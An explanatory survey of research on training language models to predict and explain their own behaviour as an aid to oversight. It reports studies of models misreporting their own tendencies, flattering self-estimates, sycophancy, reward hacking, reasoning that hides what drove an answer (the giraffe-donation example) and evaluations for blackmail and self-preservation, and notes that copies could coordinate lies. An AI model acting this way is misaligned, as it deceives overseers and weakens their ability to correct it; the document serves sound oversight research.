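# Training AI models to predict their own behaviour, as an aid to oversight and interpretability

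## What does it mean to train a model to predict its own behaviour?

Self-prediction training is further training in which researchers ask a language model what it would do with some input, run it on that input, and reward the answer if it matches what the model did. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained several commercial and open models this way in *Looking Inward*, and later work builds on their design. Most of the interest comes from people who work on oversight, which means finding out whether an AI system is doing what its developers and users intend. They hope that a model trained on enough checkable questions about itself will also accurately answer questions that nobody can easily check, such as whether it cheated in a coding task.

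### Models, sampling and training

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To produce an answer, software uses those probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. This process is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, while at temperature 1 it picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so the same model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

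A model's behaviour is therefore often a spread of answers. Binder and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10% when asked to name an animal. A perfect forecast of the second letter of its answer would give "a" a 70% chance and "e" a 30% chance.

Each layer of the network computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, as the model turns the input text into output probabilities. The activations change with every input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed from one prompt to the next. Anything that influences an answer passes through the activations, including things that never appear in the text.

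Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, then train it further to act as an assistant. This further training can use supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning pairs each prompt x with a target answer y and adjusts the weights to raise log p(y | x), the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y. In reinforcement learning, the model samples an answer instead of being given a target, a scoring rule assigns that answer a reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-reward answers more likely. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, observes that both techniques usually score each answer on its own. A model can say in one conversation that users' opinions do not sway it and then give way to a user in the next, and scoring each answer separately does not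 compare the two. Self-prediction training bases its target or reward on that comparison.

### One training item, step by step

In one prompt, *Looking Inward* asks the model to continue the number series 1, 4, 6. If the model outputs 2, the researchers record one property of that output, in this case that it is even. Then, in a new conversation with no trace of the first run, they ask the model whether its answer would be even or odd if it were given this series to continue. The correct reply is "even", which serves as the target answer in supervised fine-tuning and earns a reward in reinforcement learning. A training set consists of thousands of such items, covering many prompts and properties.

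The correct reply depends only on what the model outputs, whether or not 2 is a sensible way to continue the series. Another model might output 9, and its correct reply would be "odd". No reference book or human expert can supply the answer key, so researchers get it by sampling the model on the input in question. This makes labels easy to produce, but they can go out of date, since the training may itself change the behaviour that the model is learning to predict.

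The question is about a property of the output rather than the output itself because otherwise the model could ignore the words "suppose you were asked", continue the series as usual and answer correctly without predicting anything. Binder and colleagues also barred the model from writing out any reasoning before it replied, so that it could not write down the next number and check whether it was even. Some later researchers allow reasoning because they think harder questions need it.

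A raw self-prediction score means little without a baseline. If a model gives even numbers 80% of the time on a type of task, always guessing "even" will be right 80% of the time, regardless of the prompt. Binder and colleagues count self-prediction as a failure when it is no more accurate than this baseline.

When a model's behaviour varies from run to run, researchers can ask it for a probability. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 a small programming task and asked how likely its code was to call any of the built-in functions on a list. The model answered 0.92. One of five sampled programs did, a rate of 0.20. The score is one minus the squared error, 1 − (0.92 − 0.20)², or about 0.48. Squaring the error penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than hesitant ones.

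A model can also be asked about what it has already done. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes adding an observer to a model, a separate role that only answers questions about the model's assistant role. The observer can be asked what the assistant will do, straight after the user's message, or what it did, after the assistant's reply. In part of the training on past behaviour, the researchers instructed the assistant to adopt a trait, such as talking like a pirate, and the observer had to identify the trait from the conversation without seeing the instruction.

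### Outputs, edits, causes and internal states

The even-or-odd question is about predicting an output. People often discuss this kind of prediction alongside three other tasks, and a model could be good at one of the four and poor at the rest.

Counterfactual questions ask how a model's behaviour would differ if its input were edited in a stated way. Answering them correctly requires comparing the model's behaviour on the original and edited inputs. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) added a line such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and ran the model with and without the hint. If the model chose A with the hint and B without it, the correct answer to "if the hint were removed, how would your answer change?" is that it would change to B. If the model chose B both times, the correct answer is that nothing would change.

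A model can answer a counterfactual question correctly without explaining its behaviour, as one case from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates. Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing a function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by its first argument, rounds down and adds the second. With the arguments 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, typically as 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the parameters to a and b, the error appeared in 1 of 30.

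The question "Would renaming the parameters change your description?" therefore has a verified answer, yes, but "Why did you get the range wrong?" does not. A plausible answer to the second question is that the model relied on the names max and min and did not trace the arithmetic. Further edits supported this, since upper and lower also triggered the error, while multiplier and offset suppressed it. But that explanation is a general claim with indefinitely many consequences, and experiments can test only some of them. Karvonen and colleagues often found such explanations compelling but expected many to be partly wrong or to miss important influences, so they scored models only against the measured effects of edits. They counted an edit as changing a behaviour if the behaviour's rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by no more than 15.

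Even a correct explanation at this level only describes what in the input mattered. A report of an internal state describes the activations themselves, and it can't be checked by running the model and reading its output. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) made such reports checkable by inserting a known state into the model. Lindsey recorded a model's activations on text in capital letters, subtracted its activations on a control text, and added the difference back into the network while asking whether the model noticed an injected thought. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 reported something to do with loudness or shouting.

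A self-report is anything a model says about itself, accurate or not. A self-explanation is a self-report about what caused a particular answer or action. Introspection is self-report that depends at least partly on the model's own internal states, rather than only on public evidence about the model. Some researchers, including Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set a stricter standard. A model has privileged access if it can get information about itself that an outside observer with the same data cannot. Similarly, a pupil in class can tell directly that they are thinking about a sick grandmother, but their teacher cannot.

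Accuracy alone does not show that a model is introspecting or has privileged access. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" is a true self-report when GPT-4o makes it, but the model most likely got the sentence from its training data or its instructions. A model that predicts it will refuse to help build a bomb may be right only because nearly every commercial assistant refuses. Zeng and colleagues state that their scores cannot be used to determine whether a correct answer came from the model's own internals, a hint in the wording of the question, or general knowledge about language models.

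### Why overseers want it

Li (2026), in *Introspective Interpretability*, imagines a model that diagnoses a patient with acid reflux. A doctor who wants to know what the diagnosis was based on could ask the model. Today's models will readily answer, but little in their training has made such answers accurate. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* suggests that this is partly because standard post-training rewards accurate statements about external facts but not about the model itself. A model trained this way has learned from many human examples what an explanation of a diagnosis sounds like, but it has never been penalised for misdescribing how it reached its own.

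The usual alternative is to read what the model wrote. A transcript monitor is a second model that judges the first by the text of its conversation, sometimes including the reasoning that many models write before they answer. But the text can leave out what drove the answer. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and added that the user would donate to a good or a bad cause depending on whether the estimate fell above or below a threshold. In one run, an estimate of 40 million or less would send money to the good cause. The estimate in Claude Opus 4.6's summarised reasoning fell from 54 million to 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while the reasoning repeatedly described the number as honest. A suspicious reader might notice the downward drift, but establishing that the bet caused it took many runs, some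 with the good cause below the threshold and some with it above.

The size of the gap varies with the model and the test. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined openly available reasoning models that had followed misleading hints. When the written reasoning acknowledged the hint, the final answer left it out 55.4% of the time. In 11.8% of all influenced cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it. Written reasoning may also be getting less useful as a source. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as showing "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models".

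Researchers can study a model's activations instead of its text. Doing this rigorously takes what Li calls painstaking manual analysis, which is hard to extend to the largest models and impractical for ordinary users. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) attributes the difficulty to the complex structure of the activations. Activation decoders, which are models trained to answer questions in words about another model's activations, reduce the labour. But they can recover only what is encoded in the activations they receive, and they are prone to making things up.

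A model that can answer questions about itself is appealing because it is already running, it already uses its own activations, and anyone can question it. But if researchers can check an answer by running the model, they could do that without asking the question. Binder and colleagues concede this about their tasks, and Karvonen and colleagues concede it about predicting the effects of edits. The case for the training therefore depends on transfer from questions that researchers can answer easily and reliably to questions that they can't. In the giraffe example, an experimenter who already suspects the bet can reverse it and measure the result. An experimenter who doesn't know what is lowering the estimate would need the model to name the bet unprompted, which is harder than the tasks with answer keys.

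Whether the approach works depends on whether the model's answers carry useful information beyond what a guesser could get from its overall habits, and whether they still do on kinds of question that were absent from training.

A model's predictions of its own behaviour may come from introspection, or they may be forecasts that any good observer could make. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* raises this doubt about its own observer, which learns only from visible outputs. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) also ask whether a model's description of itself is about that model or about AI assistants in general. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results on privileged access mixed. An accurate forecast is useful to an overseer whatever its source, but if an outside model can make the same forecast equally well, the overseer has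 little reason to rely on the model under suspicion.

Training a model to predict its own behaviour improves safety only if the model's answers expose misconduct that other methods miss, and continue to do so when its other training has given it reasons to conceal that misconduct. Better self-knowledge could also make oversight harder. Binder and colleagues point out that two copies of a model, each able to predict what the other would say, could tell consistent lies without communicating, although the models they trained showed no clear improvement on a test of that kind of coordination.

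## How well do models predict themselves without such training?

Models without this training are poor at predicting their own general tendencies, and they could have got most of their correct predictions by describing AI assistants in general. The best evidence comes from Blandfort and Pawar, who measured how often various models did things such as giving in to a user or lying under pressure, then asked the models to predict those rates. They also collected forecasts made without asking the model about itself, to see whether asking added anything.

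### Measuring a tendency and predicting it

One of their nine evaluations tests sycophancy. The model answers a multiple-choice exam question, and the user then insists that a different option is right. The questions come from MMLU, a standard collection covering 57 subjects, with 20 used per subject. Each subject is one condition, and its measured rate is the share of correct first answers that the model abandons. The researchers get a prediction by describing the situation and asking the model how many times out of 100 it would change its answer.

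The other evaluations work the same way. Three more use short questions and answers: one measures accuracy on MMLU, one offers extra exam points for choosing an option the model believes is wrong (a form of reward hacking), and one checks whether decisions about loans or parole depend on the applicant's demographics. A fifth pressures the model to assert things it otherwise rejects. The remaining four have the model act as an agent. PropensityBench puts it under increasing pressure to use a forbidden tool. Two simulate an airline help desk, where one counts forbidden changes to bookings and the other counts hand-offs to a human. The last gives the model chances to blackmail someone, leak secrets or let a person die.

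Six of the study's twelve model entries are small or mid-size models. The other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each run with and without reasoning.

The main score is the Pearson correlation between predicted rates p and measured rates m across the conditions of an evaluation:

r = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / √[Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² · Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²]

Here p̄ and m̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions and the behaviour have a perfect positive linear relation, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. A model can therefore score well by predicting where it is more likely to misbehave, even if its predictions are too high or too low overall.

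When asked how often it would cave in, Llama-3.3-70B answered 0% for every subject. Each pᵢ then equals p̄, so the formula's numerator and denominator are both zero and r is undefined, which the researchers score as 0. An answer of 0% might be roughly right for a model that seldom caves in, but an overseer can't use it to identify which subjects to worry about. When Llama saw the exact questions and predicted its behaviour on each, its predictions reached r = +0.20. Using the other models' average rate of caving in as the forecast, which doesn't require asking Llama anything, gave r = +0.37.

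Even a perfect forecaster would not reach a correlation of 1, because the measured rates are noisy. A model that abandons correct answers under pressure 30% of the time will abandon 6 of 20 on average, but 4 or 8 would be no surprise. Blandfort and Pawar simulated this error to find each evaluation's noise ceiling, the correlation a perfect forecaster could expect for a given model. They dropped model-evaluation pairs if the ceiling was below about 0.71 or the model's behaviour never varied, which left 93 of 108. They chose their prompts using one set of conditions and wrote down their main claims before scoring the rest. Nine of the thirteen claims held, one held in part and three failed.

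### Taking the self out of the question

The table gives the average correlation for the main kinds of forecast.

| Basis of the forecast | Mean r |
|---|---|
| Description of the situation; model asked about itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation; model asked about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| Model's measured rates in other conditions; model asked about itself | +0.19 |
| The same measured rates; a separate analyst model asked | +0.28 |
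| Exact test items; model asked about itself | +0.24 |
| Exact test items; model asked about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| Exact test items; average of other models' answers about themselves | +0.35 |
| Average measured behaviour of the other models | +0.53 |

Models predict themselves better when they have more information. A bare description tells a model almost nothing useful, while showing it the exact items raises the correlation to +0.24, still only about a quarter of the maximum the noise ceilings allow.

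The generic-subject control gives a model the same information but asks about capable AI agents in general instead of "you". When models could see the exact items, the answers about agents in general predicted a model's behaviour as well as its answers about itself did. The difference was −0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to +0.03.

This control could fail if the description still addresses the model as "you", because the model might imagine its own response and report that, even when the final question is about AI in general. So the researchers rewrote the descriptions in the third person and repeated the comparison on the six smaller models. With the exact items, questions about the model itself scored +0.37 and generic questions scored +0.38.

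The figure of +0.35 for other models' answers is weaker evidence against self-prediction than it looks, because an average of several forecasts usually beats a single one as some of the errors cancel. It is fairer to score each model's answers separately against every model's behaviour. On average, the answers correlated at +0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and at +0.25 with the behaviour of the others. The +0.53 is also an unfair target for self-prediction, since it is based on actual runs of other models in the same conditions. Blandfort and Pawar use it to estimate how much behaviour the models have in common.

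Other models could use a model's record to predict its behaviour at least as well as the model itself could. Claude Sonnet 4, the separate analyst, made better forecasts from a model's past rates than the model did. That might only mean that Claude Sonnet 4 is a better forecaster, so the researchers also had each of the six smaller models read every model's record. Their predictions averaged +0.24 when they read their own record and +0.25 when they read another model's.

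Their explanation is that models learn a general picture of AI assistants from text written about them.

### A shift in the flattering direction

Models give different predictions when the question asks about "you" rather than about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, models given only a description predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When they were given the exact items, the gap was 9 points. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted rates 7 points higher for themselves. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is more exploratory than their main claims.

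The shift is relative to the generic answer, which can itself be wrong. On reward hacking, the generic answers were 0.31 higher than the measured rates on average, while the answers about the model itself were 0.02 too low. On PropensityBench, both were too low, the generic answers by 0.35 and the answers about the model itself by 0.42. Across all nine evaluations, self-reports from a description were 0.19 below the measured rates on average, and generic answers were 0.07 below.

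Part of the reason seems to be that models answer "would you" questions with a statement of policy. In the wording experiment on the smaller models, 72% of answers were exactly zero when the question was about the model itself, compared with 49% when the same question was about assistants in general. Sampled explanations fit this interpretation. Models asked about themselves said they would not do such a thing, while models asked the generic question estimated how often assistants do it. Describing the misconduct more plainly made the denials stronger. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction for reward hacking fell from 0.75 to 0.00 when the prompt explained that the behaviour meant picking a wrong answer for points.

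An overseer who asks a model about itself therefore tends to get a lower estimate and a ranking of the risks that is no better. When nobody can measure the behaviour directly, Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking about AI agents in general or using measurements from a similar model.

### Larger models and mistaken identity

The study found no clear sign that frontier models predict their own behaviour better than smaller models do. On four of the short question-and-answer evaluations, the frontier models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17. The comparison excluded the agentic evaluations because some frontier models never misbehaved in them, which left nothing to rank.

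That interval is wider than the researchers had hoped, and it does not rule out a modest improvement. Across the twelve entries, models with higher exam accuracy tended to give better self-reports (r = +0.48), though a sample this small could easily produce such a trend by chance (p ≈ 0.12). Other results suggest that any gain is in general forecasting. When the frontier models saw the exact items, their predictions matched the smaller models' behaviour about as well as they matched their own.

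Newer models also struggle with more basic facts about themselves. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) asked recent Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without the system prompt that normally tells them. They knew their family, such as Claude, but not their tier (Haiku, Sonnet or Opus) or version. They also underestimated their abilities. Claude Fable 5.2 and the much smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own score on the Epoch Capability Index, a general measure of model capability.

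Variengien then gave models web access and let them write code to test themselves. Their estimates barely changed, and most of the change came from working out when their training data ended and inferring that they must have been released later. These are quick experimental results, but they fit the idea that models form their beliefs about themselves from text about earlier systems. These models were trained on huge numbers of hard tasks, but their reports about their abilities reflect little of that experience.

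In an earlier benchmark, *Know Thyself?* (2025), models could also generally name their own family but mostly failed to pick out their own writing, although that information should have helped. They tended to attribute text to GPT or Claude, families that their written reasoning associated with high quality.

### When questionnaires predict behaviour

Researchers also give models personality questionnaires, which are inexpensive to run and far less tied to particular test items. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) studied when the answers predict a model's behaviour. They tested eleven models on four tasks: a card game that measures risk-taking, a sycophancy test in which the model is shown a conflicting opinion on a moral dilemma, a test of whether stated confidence matches accuracy, and a test of implicit bias.

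The type of questionnaire made a large difference. The Big Five inventory measures broad traits through statements such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious". The other questionnaire, based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, asks about intentions in the specific task, such as flipping cards carefully in a game. When the questionnaire and the task shared a conversation, the task-specific answers correlated with behaviour at +0.40 on average, excluding implicit bias, which is within the range for people. The best Big Five traits correlated with it at +0.06 to +0.07.

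Much of this link depended on the shared conversation. When Kocielnik and colleagues ran the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy fell from +0.47 to −0.07. The models' questionnaire answers were fairly consistent between the two setups (+0.59), but their behaviour in one was unrelated to their behaviour in the other (−0.02). Each questionnaire came in two versions that described different policies, such as judging independently or deferring when unsure, and it influenced the behaviour it was supposed to predict, because models tended to adopt whichever policy they had just read about.

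The separate-conversation results are the ones relevant to an overseer, because a model will usually act in a different conversation from the one in which someone questions it. Some correlations persisted across conversations. The correlation for honesty fell only from +0.67 in the same conversation to +0.53 in separate ones, although the researchers call this provisional because the questionnaire's design ruled out one of their checks. The correlation for implicit bias was similar in both settings but negative, at −0.59 in the same conversation and −0.66 in separate ones. The more strongly a model stated an intention to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its responses were. When the tasks were pooled, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation. Assigning the models personas made their self-reports more consistent but did not restore the correlation for any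 of the other nine.

Kocielnik and colleagues attribute the surviving links to training's influence on both what a model says and what it does. That influence wouldn't require the model to inspect its own tendencies.

Some findings also suggest that questionnaires can help people choose between models, because models that differed in their self-reports tended to differ in their behaviour too. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) casts doubt on this. It compared models' answers to a questionnaire designed for language models with human ratings of what the models did. The average correlation was 0.09, although the ratings were reliable enough to allow a correlation of at least 0.55. Human raters saw clear differences in how guarded the models were, but the models' ratings of their own guardedness correlated with those judgements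 at −0.14. Within individual models, *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found an inconsistent relationship between self-ratings and behaviour. For several traits, higher self-ratings went with less of the behaviour.

### Does a generic answer mean no self-knowledge?

A generic answer can be correct. If the same subjects are hard for all models, perfect self-knowledge would produce the same ranking as general knowledge about AI. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of each behaviour is specific to a model. They calculated the model-specific share as 1 − (s/c)², where s is the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of the others, and c is the noise ceiling. For example, if s = 0.6 and c = 0.9, the share is about 0.56.

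The share was about 0.04 for exam accuracy and 0.10 for reward hacking, so failing to beat the generic question on those two is little evidence about self-knowledge. The share was about 0.97 for forbidden changes at the airline desk. But that evaluation had only seven scored conditions, and the model saw only the opening of each long interaction, so its predictions may have been weak because such interactions are hard to forecast.

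The demographic-bias evaluation is a better test because about 76% of the variation was specific to the model, and the model could see the whole question. Asking about the model itself and asking about AI agents in general both scored +0.26. Even here, the 76% is an upper limit on what a model could report, since it may be unable to put some of its stable quirks into words.

The generic-subject control also can't rule out that a model draws on itself when it answers about others. In an early analysis of exam accuracy, models saw the exact questions and predicted a named other model's results. Their predictions were closer to their own results (+0.28) than to the named model's (+0.21). Working through a question seems to engage the model's own way of answering it, whichever model it is making predictions about. Its predictions would then contain information about itself, though it would not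 recognise it as such. The effect was too small to matter much, since the overall advantage for a model's own behaviour on the held-out conditions was the 0.02 reported above.

Self-predictions may also contain more than shared knowledge. Those made from the exact items still had a correlation of +0.12 with behaviour (interval +0.05 to +0.20) after subtracting what the other models' average behaviour could predict. The remaining correlation might reflect self-knowledge, or a generic reading of the items that the other models' average happened to miss.

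To test whether models know more than they admit, the researchers used a survey technique in which the respondent says only how many behaviours on a list it would engage in, without admitting to any particular one. On the smaller models this recovered no signal (r = 0.00). Other attempts to get round the denials each worked on one model at most. The researchers accept that they cannot fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting. They also cannot tell whether the frontier models that never misbehaved had recognised that they were being tested.

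The findings concern rates across many situations. Predicting one response to one prompt is a different task, which Claude Opus 4.7 attempted without training when it made its overconfident forecast about its own code in the benchmark by Zeng and colleagues. Results on such tasks vary by model. Before a fine-tuning experiment, Blandfort and Pawar asked four open models to predict properties of their next response, such as its second word. They compared each model's accuracy with a baseline, the score it would have got by always giving the most common answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 62.2% of the time and Gemma-4-31B 52.9%, against baselines of about 38% to 39%. Llama-3.3-70B barely beat its baseline, at 45.8% against 43.2%, and Qwen3-30B did worse than its baseline, at 34.2% against 42.6%.

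Tests that avoid self-report also find that models have some ability to predict themselves. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) adapted an approach from animal research to test whether models could strategically use knowledge of their own states. It found increasingly strong evidence that frontier models released since early 2024 can use their own confidence and anticipate the answers they would give.

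## How is self-prediction trained, and does the skill transfer?

Training makes models better at answering checkable questions about their own behaviour. The improvement extends to new prompts and topics, and sometimes to new types of question. The improvement is much less reliable when models have to explain in their own words why they did something, which is the skill an overseer would most want.

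### Predicting short outputs

Binder and colleagues trained their models on six kinds of prompt. In three, the model had to continue a Wikipedia sentence, a list of countries or a list of colours. In two others, it made choices that revealed a preference for wealth or power, and in the sixth it answered multiple-choice science questions. The roughly 30,000 training questions were about simple properties of the model's output at temperature 0, such as its second character or whether it began with a vowel. The researchers made only one pass through the data, to limit memorisation.

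The tests used six other kinds of prompt, including lists of animals, sentences from stories and MMLU exam questions, but kept the same properties. For example, a model that had practised predicting the second letter of the next country it would name had to predict the second letter of the next animal. The tests therefore measure transfer to new content, but not to new types of question.

GPT-4o's average accuracy on the new prompts rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Llama 3.1 70B reached 48.5% after training, while GPT-3.5 remained notably weaker. Some of the increase may come from fewer refusals, which the researchers counted as wrong answers. Before training, the models refused about half of the questions about their hypothetical behaviour, often saying that a language model cannot predict what it would have said. After training, they answered most of these questions.

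The models' probabilities are better evidence that they learned something about themselves. When Llama predicted the second letter of an animal name, the average gap between its predicted probabilities and the measured frequencies fell from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points. The training data recorded only the output at temperature 0, so it contained no information about how often the model would give other answers. The gap fell less for some of the other properties Llama predicted.

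The method failed on longer outputs. Most models did no better than always giving the most common answer when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a reply. Predicting even the third word of an output was too hard for GPT-4o. Binder and colleagues suspect that a trained model internally works out the start of its answer and uses that to determine the property it was asked about. A model that must reply immediately could do this for a word or two but not for a whole review. They did not test this explanation. This is a serious limitation for oversight, because misconduct such as cheating on a coding task unfolds over a long series of outputs.

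Training also did little for other kinds of self-knowledge. The Situational Awareness Dataset tests a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. GPT-4o scored 0.47 on it before training and 0.48 after. A control version, trained on similar tasks with worked examples in the prompt so that it didn't need to predict itself, scored 0.49. The one clear improvement was on a task about predicting tokens, which closely resembles the training. The score on that task rose from 0.26 to 0.41, while the control's stayed at 0.26.

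### Nine types of question

Zeng and colleagues widened the range of questions. In their benchmark, they apply nine types of question to maths problems, programming tasks, potentially harmful requests and tests for social bias.

| Question put to the model | Form of the answer |
|---|---|
| Would this edit change your answer? | Yes or no |
| How likely is this edit to change your answer? | Probability |
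| Which of these three edits is most likely to change your answer? | Choice |
| Which part of the prompt, if removed, would affect your answer most? | Choice |
| What small edit would change your answer? | Edited prompt |
| What would your full output be? | Text |
| How likely is your output to have this feature? | Probability |
| How likely are you to answer correctly? | Probability |
| How confident did you say you were in your answer? | Probability |

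Strong models can get even the yes-or-no question wrong. One maths problem asks for the combined weight of Grace, who weighs 125 pounds, and Alex, who weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much. The correct answer is 623 pounds. The researchers added a note that gave Alex's recorded weight as 497 pounds, one pound too low. GPT-5.5 then changed its answer to 622 in nine runs out of ten, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. Both had predicted that they would ignore the note and do the arithmetic. Claude Opus 4.7 made the same prediction and was right, since it changed its answer in only three runs. The mistaken predictions resemble the answers about misconduct that Blandfort and Pawar collected, in which models stated a policy when asked for a forecast.

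As with the even-or-odd questions, raw accuracy needs a baseline. If edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, it can score 0.95 by always saying "no". Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract a baseline b from the raw score s:

skill = s − b

For yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, b is the score for always giving the most common correct answer. The model in the example has s = 0.95 and b = 0.95, so its skill is 0. If edits changed another model's answer half the time, b would be 0.50, and a raw score of s = 0.80 would give a skill of 0.30. For questions about probabilities, b is the score for always giving the average measured value.

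The scale runs from −1 to 1, but no model can score more than 1 − b. The first model would score only 0.05 even if its predictions were perfect, so a low skill score can reflect either stable behaviour or poor self-knowledge. The two tasks that ask for text have a baseline of zero, so any partial success counts as skill. Zeng and colleagues note that these two tasks contribute heavily to the average across all nine.

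Among the 18 models tested without extra training, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average skill, at +0.147. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, scored −0.007, slightly worse than the baseline.

### Finding edits that are hard to predict

To train models on these questions, researchers need many edits whose effects are not obvious. Changing a price in a maths problem from 320 dollars to 250 will almost certainly change the answer, and adding a note about when someone wrote the problem will almost certainly leave it unchanged, so a model learns nothing about itself by predicting either result.

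Zeng and colleagues automated the search with a loop that generates, tests and revises edits. They started with roughly 100 public datasets, excluding the four used for the benchmark. For each prompt, a separate language model listed the elements that might affect the answer and proposed edits. They instructed it to include some edits that looked harmless but would change the answer, and others that looked important but would not. The software then ran the original and edited prompts through the target model, which they would later train. If an edit did not have the intended effect, the software returned the result to the model that had proposed it for another attempt. It discarded edits that never worked.

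The first model often guessed wrong about what would sway the target. This wasted some effort but did not corrupt the labels, because each label recorded what the target actually did. The same edit could appear in a yes-or-no question, a question about probability or a choice among three edits. After balancing, Llama-3.1-8B had between 1,088 and 1,275 training examples for each type of question.

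### Rewards and results

The researchers then used reinforcement learning. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and software scored every answer. An answer in an unreadable format received nothing. A readable one received 0.5 plus a task score between 0 and 1:

- For yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, the task score was 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was not.
- For a stated probability, it was one minus the squared error, as in the benchmark.
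- For a predicted output, it was the similarity between the predicted text and the recorded one.
- For a proposed edit, it was 0 if the model's answer stayed the same. If the answer changed, the score was the similarity between the edited and original prompts, which favoured small edits.

Training makes answers that score above the average of the 16 more likely and those below it less likely. Unlike Binder and colleagues, Zeng and colleagues let the model write out some reasoning first.

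In early tests on Llama-3.1-8B, the model learned to predict which edits would change its answer better when the reward gave partial credit for near misses. The researchers measured this with AUROC, the chance that the model rates a random edit that changes its answer above a random edit that does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. The squared-error reward, which credits near misses, led to an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.57 for a simpler reward that checked only whether the prediction fell on the right side.

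Training on a mixture of question types raised average skill in all three models tested: Llama-3.1-8B, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. It also helped the 4-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. But the gains can be small. When Llama-3.1-8B trained only on estimating how often an edit would change its answer, its average skill across the benchmark rose from −0.007 to a peak of +0.070 in a single run. A run with 13 times as much data of the same type peaked at +0.037 and then declined, so the small gain was probably not due to a lack of data.

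The training had mixed effects on general ability. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, Llama's accuracy rose from 44.3% to 46.9%, while Qwen3-8B's fell from 74.3% to 69.7% and GPT-OSS-20B's from 73.6% to 68.5%. Zeng and colleagues call these drops of about five points modest, but a developer might hesitate to accept them for a skill with no direct use.

### From one type of question to another

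To measure transfer, Zeng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on one type of question at a time and tested it on the others. The model improved in many of these pairings, though how much depended heavily on which type it had been trained on.

Supervised fine-tuning on the same data did much worse. The model's performance collapsed on questions outside the formats it had trained on, and adding reinforcement learning afterwards did not fix this. Binder and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning, and their models improved on little besides the properties they had trained on.

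In a harder experiment, Zeng and colleagues took their training data from long conversations. They used Bloom, a tool for automated behavioural tests, to study 20 behaviours such as self-preservation. One language model played the user and supplied any tool results, and another scored how strongly the target model showed the behaviour. The software then went back to some point in the conversation, changed something and replayed the rest. For example, the user might now mention being on the hiring committee of an AI safety team, to test whether the target would assess the user's research field more favourably. The target had to predict its new score without seeing either conversation in full.

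Training on these conversations alone raised GPT-OSS-20B's and Llama-3.1-8B's skill on the ordinary benchmark, even though the task and material were very different. But it lowered Qwen3-8B's skill. Training directly on the single-turn questions had a larger and more reliable effect.

In these conversations, nearly all the scores for self-preservation and deliberate underperformance on research were also 1 or 2, near the bottom of the scale. A model that almost never misbehaves in tests provides few examples for learning to predict when it would. Training data may therefore be scarcest for the rare, serious misconduct that overseers most want to anticipate.

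### Starting from surprising behaviour

Most earlier research on training models to explain themselves planted a known cause, such as a suggested answer, and checked whether the model acknowledged it. Karvonen and colleagues wanted causes that nobody had planted, so they built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a pipeline that finds unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and identifies what triggers it. The earlier example of Gemma and the misleading parameter names came from CHIVE.

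CHIVE starts by sampling the target model repeatedly on each of many thousands of prompts. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and about 9% involve tools or system prompts. An investigator model reads the responses and flags any unexpected behaviour that appears in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour, such as whether a response misstates a function's range. A different model applies that question, unchanged, to every later response, so the behaviour's rates stay comparable.

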